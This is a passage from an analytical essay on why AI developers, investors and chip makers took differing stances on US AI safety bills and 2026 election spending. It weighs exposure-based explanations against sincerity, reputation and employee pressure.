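One difference is liability. Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to specify that it creates no civil liability, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. AnIntent reports that OpenAI had also supported a separate Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Suppose a liability rule gave a developer a 0.5% annual chance of owing $200 billion. The expected cost would be $1 billion a year, which has a present value of $10 billion at a 10% discount rate, twice the assumed cost of testing. OpenAI may therefore have judged the two bills by what they could cost it.

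OpenAI's alternatives had also changed. By 2026 two large states had safety laws, and industry lobbyists were urging other states to copy them and create a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer a uniform rule. DuPont made a similar choice when it backed an international treaty on CFCs rather than risk a stricter American law.

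Meta's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to explain by size alone, because most of its income comes from advertising. But it had been publishing the weights of its models, and it asked the European Union to exempt open-source systems from some rules. A developer that publishes weights can't take them back or monitor how people use them, so it could face more risk from a liability rule than one that keeps its weights private. Meta's absolute stake in SB 1047 may therefore have been larger than the AI share of its business suggests. Meta was milder about SB 53, which it called a step in the right direction after the bill passed.

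The exposure thesis predicts fairly well which rules AI developers resist most, but it predicts poorly which developers resist most. When a rule costs little to comply with, a company's position may depend more on its business model and its expectations about other rules than on how much of its value depends on AI.

### Who paid for the 2026 election campaigns?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Two networks led the spending:

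| Network | What it wants | Main known backers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic ($20 million to an affiliated nonprofit), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |

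The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who co-wrote the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the opponents of regulation probably gained little in that seat.

The AI super PACs' main target may have been politicians outside the races they funded. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes Leading the Future as following the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a large fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation. If this strategy works, a few expensive races can influence legislators who never face an attack advert. It seems to have worked badly here. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested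 general election races by late October, and most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public totals for AI industry political money differ because they count different things. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in fundraising. *Beneficiaries*, Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed, listed $75.1 million from AI industry sources to Leading the Future's main super PAC. Some of the difference may have gone to an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. The tracker's total for all federal recipients was over $207 million, but nearly a third of that went to Donald Trump ($42 million) and Fairshake ($23.8 million),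 whose interests extend well beyond AI.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites another finding by The Intercept, that over $30 million of Leading the Future's money passed through companies recently set up in Delaware. One watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. Whether or not it did, the practice makes it harder to see who spent the money and what they were trying to protect.

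Meta funds its own super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and supports another jointly with Google, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). This is substantial lobbying for companies that took no public position on several of the bills.

The spending makes little sense if its only purpose was to stop existing rules. In the earlier example, publishing safety plans would cost a developer about $500 million, so making such a rule four percentage points less likely would be worth $20 million. A permanent halt to training would cost a single-business developer $1.16 trillion, so making a halt just 0.012 percentage points less likely would be worth about $140 million. Donors may therefore oppose cheap rules because they expect expensive ones to follow. But this argument can justify almost any amount of spending, so the amount alone is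 poor evidence that donors think this way.

A donor's stance also isn't always the company's. Brockman's donations suggest that OpenAI opposes state safety laws, but its statement on SB 315 suggests that it supports them. Several of the climate studies inferred a firm's side from its executives' donations, and that method could be badly misleading with so few companies. Anthropic's case is different because the company itself gave money. It barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but such a gift can still free up other donors' money for campaigns.

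### What else could explain the differences?

Anthropic could gain a cost advantage from a rule that hurt its competitors more, as in Kennard's model. But SB 315 doesn't burden small competitors, because it covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI also asked California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that large companies could more easily bear. It probably wouldn't have done so if it wanted to drive out startups with paperwork, although the request may have made its other demands more popular.

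The rules could still favour one large developer over another. Suppose an audit law requires $500 million of safety work a year, and one developer already does $400 million of it and another does $100 million. The first would have to add $100 million and the second $400 million. These costs are mostly fixed, so unlike the per-unit costs in Kennard's example, they don't raise the market price unless a competitor leaves the market. An extra $400 million a year is unlikely to drive out Google, so the first developer's advantage is probably real but small.

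A company may support a rule because it already does what the rule requires. According to a press release from State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, the bill creates "a level playing field" by codifying voluntary commitments made by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All four would therefore have to change little to comply. But only Anthropic endorsed the bill, so already meeting a rule is not enough to produce support. OpenAI told Newsom that the European code contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and used this to argue for an exemption. Prior compliance explains mild opposition better than it explains support.

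People who think AI could kill millions may accept a rule that costs their company money. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 even though his company, xAI, was building the kind of models the bill would cover. But a rule that slowed the leading developers might also have helped xAI catch up, so his support is consistent with both concern about AI's dangers and commercial interest.

Leaders at both Anthropic and OpenAI talk about catastrophic risk more than most. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 OpenAI's Altman and Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Yet Brockman is one of the largest donors to the main group seeking light regulation. Stated beliefs therefore don't separate the two companies very well. Leaders who agree about the danger may also disagree about whether state laws reduce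 it.

A reputation for supporting safety rules may help a developer recruit and keep staff who care about safety. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter during a wider push for regulation that month. Since staff at all four companies signed, pressure from employees can't easily explain why the companies' positions differed, unless Anthropic's staff are much more likely to leave over the issue. The public mood helps explain the timing, because hostility to data centres and fear of losing jobs made open opposition to regulation more damaging to a company's reputation in 2026 than in 2024.

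Developers could also be competing on reputation. White told Michigan Public that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". If Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer, supporting regulation is good advertising, and a competitor gains less by taking the same position. This would explain why two companies with similar assets took different positions in 2024 and 2025, but not why they agreed about SB 315.

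### Is Anthropic's support sincere?

Critics argue that Anthropic supports safety rules only while they are cheap. The strongest evidence is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that Politico published in October 2026. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The draft required outside evaluators to assess developers, but evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the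 harm of leaving it available.

The bill would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Four months earlier, Anthropic had recommended that Congress leave state laws alone unless a federal law matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. It had also said that complying with a federal law should not protect a developer from liability under other laws. The bill is hard to reconcile with the recommendation on state laws.

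The June framework listed requiring the government to go to court as an option, so including that requirement was not a reversal. Anthropic had also suggested that governments might start with lighter rules and revisit them as models improved. But under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have had to pass another law to strengthen the rules.

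Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself after the government targeted it. Anthropic had lost access to its two newest models for 18 days that June, so it had good reason to fear arbitrary power. The draft was also better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security and the dangers of automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the criticism that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

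The dispute extends beyond legislation. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably don't all object for the same reason.

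The exposure thesis would predict Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause alone. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cost a developer about three times as much if its competitors didn't wait and took a tenth of its customers. A selfish developer would therefore prefer a shared rule to a unilateral promise, but so would a sincere one that expected less careful competitors to take the lead while it waited. The decision shows that Anthropic won't make every sacrifice for safety, though safety may still matter to it.

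Anthropic said it spent money on politics because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to groups opposing regulation, according to WYSU (2026). The $20 million gift is hard to interpret. It is a large sum for a nonprofit but about 0.001% of Anthropic's later value. It supported rules that Anthropic could easily afford to follow, and it opposed federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate safeguards.

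The sceptics seem right that Anthropic's support weakens as rules become more expensive or give officials more power. Their claim that the support is only a business tactic is less convincing, because Anthropic could have stayed silent about SB 53, as most of its competitors did, and avoided a quarrel with the richest political network in its industry.

### What do chip makers and investors stand to lose?

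Rules on developers can also hurt the companies that supply and finance them. Chip makers would lose almost nothing from a rule requiring developers to publish safety plans, but a halt to training could sharply reduce their sales, because developers could use their research chips to serve more customers instead of ordering new ones.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also benefits when many companies can build and run models. In July 2026 it joined Microsoft, Palantir, Mozilla and others in an alliance to develop and share open AI tools. Users of these tools still need chips, though the tools may compete with the models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. A rule restricting open models could therefore hurt Nvidia while helping some of its largest customers.

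So far Nvidia's main political fights have been about export controls, which limit where it can sell. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly reaching China through a customer. Nvidia's focus on export controls is consistent with its exposure, since they threaten its current sales more than any safety law now in force does.

Investors have been more active in the elections. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million, two and a half times Anthropic's February gift. Axios reported that Leading the Future's main super PAC raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from venture capital. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) also lists Joe Lonsdale of the investment firm 8VC among the network's main figures.

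Holding shares in many startups may give venture investors little protection from a severe AI rule if most of those startups sell AI, because the rule could hurt nearly all of them at once. Laws like SB 315 threaten these investors less, because most startups fall below the revenue thresholds. The investors' political spending therefore matches their exposure only if they fear stricter rules later or expect the costs to reach startups through the models they buy. The spending may also be ideological. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* describes Andreessen as pursuing a "techno-libertarian agenda" that also benefits his firm's AI investments. When an investor's beliefs and financial interests favor the same policies, we can't tell from his donations which matters more.

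### What did researchers find in 100 news articles?

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies influence regulation, from lobbying and political donations to hiring former officials. The researchers call these methods mechanisms of regulatory capture, which happens when regulators consistently adopt policies that the regulated companies favour.

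They looked for the mechanisms in 100 articles: 25 drawn at random from a collection that members of the research group had shared with each other, and 75 from Reuters coverage of AI summits and European negotiations between late 2023 and early 2025. They found 249 instances. The most common justification for avoiding regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%.

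The choice of articles strongly affected the findings. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set, which was drawn from articles collected because they concerned industry influence, but in only 3% of the Reuters set. The figure of 249 therefore doesn't show how common these practices are. The Reuters set may also undercount lobbying, because news coverage favours conflict and a quiet meeting between a lobbyist and an official may never become public.

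Judging the articles was also difficult. Two people labelled each one independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, agreed on at least one in another 44, and agreed on none in 35. They then discussed their disagreements and left out any mechanism they couldn't agree on. This made the labels more careful, but another pair of researchers might reach different ones.

The list also covers much more than resistance to safety rules, including breaking copyright and privacy laws, exaggerating what AI can do, and governments repeating companies' arguments. A company could use several of these methods while supporting SB 315.

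Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and does not show whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. It can show that many kinds of influence occur, and its list could help other researchers know what to look for. It can't test the exposure thesis, because the researchers didn't compare companies by what they stood to lose. They might also have missed relevant companies, because they kept only Reuters articles with certain words in the title, which included "OpenAI", "Google" and "Meta" but not "Anthropic".

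### How much can six companies show?

Of the six developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported SB 315. They were also the only single-business firms in the group, since xAI had become part of SpaceX. Two supporters picked at random from the six would be this pair one time in 15, so the match would be weak evidence even if the companies had decided independently. But OpenAI may have supported the law partly because Anthropic already did.

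Six developers' positions on four bills don't provide 24 independent observations, because the same few executives decide a company's position each time and legislators write each new bill after seeing what defeated the last one. Adding more bills therefore provides less new evidence than adding independent cases would. Counting silence as opposition, or attributing a trade association's view to every member, would also change the result.

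More importantly, the table contains no rule that would destroy much of a developer's value, so it can't show whether companies that accept a $5 billion cost would accept one of $1 trillion. The SAFE AI Act would be a better test because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. If exposure determines a developer's stance, Anthropic and OpenAI should resist that power much harder than they resisted audits, and harder than Google does. If Anthropic supported that power and OpenAI fought it, their similar exposure could not explain the difference.
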